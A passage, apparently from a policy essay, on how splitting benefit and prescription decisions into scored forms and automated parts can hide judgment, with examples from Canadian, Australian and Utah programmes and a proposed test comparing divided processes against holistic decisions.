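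An agency could hide judgment in the disability claim in a similar way. Suppose it replaces the open conversation about need with a form that scores ten daily tasks from 0 to 3, and a program converts the total into hours of help. One applicant can't wash or dress without help and scores 3 on each, for a total of 6. Another can do all ten tasks, but multiple sclerosis makes six of them slow and exhausting, so she scores 1 on each of those and also totals 6. The program gives both applicants the same hours. A person still conducts the interview and fills in the form, but the form's designer has already decided to count exhaustion task by task and ignore its cumulative effect.

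The Canadian directive could give a department a reason to divide a decision this way. If the department assesses the scoring form, the calculation and the identity check as separate systems, each may get a lower impact level than the whole claim would. Assessing the whole claim first would prevent this. The same problem arises when a firm sets approval rules for each of an AI agent's actions but overlooks the actions' combined effect.

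The best answer to the objection is that a written division is easier to criticise than a habit. Utah published its drug list, doctors and pharmacists objected to particular drugs, and the state proposed changes within months. A busy doctor who approves renewals without looking closely also separates routine cases from difficult ones, but nobody else can see how. Australia's new disability insurance law gains some of this advantage by requiring the agency to publish its decision trees, though only a week before adopting them.

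Publication helps only with the choices that outsiders can recognise. An agency can look for the others by having officials decide some claims as a whole, without the form. Suppose two officials working this way agree on the hours of help in 75 of 100 claims. If the divided process gives the same hours as one of them about as often, the division probably loses little. If it matches in only 55, the agency should examine the extra disagreements to find out what the form leaves out. Utah's comparison between the AI and its reviewers is only a partial test of what division loses, because the reviewers worked from information the AI had collected.

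The range of automated decisions can also grow once a trial is under way. In Stanford Law School's *Utah is experimenting with a new role for AI*, Michelle Mello, a Stanford professor of law and health policy, regards most of the drugs in the Utah trial as low-risk but warns about "scope creep". Doctronic hopes to add more drugs, possibly including injectable ones. Bruce (2026) reports in *Utah's AI physician experiment expands* that by October, Utah also had pilots with Legion, Nolla and August AI. Legion's system renews some psychiatric medicines. Each extension needs its own test, because an AI's ability to renew a blood-pressure drug safely is only weak evidence that it would notice a patient's depression getting worse.
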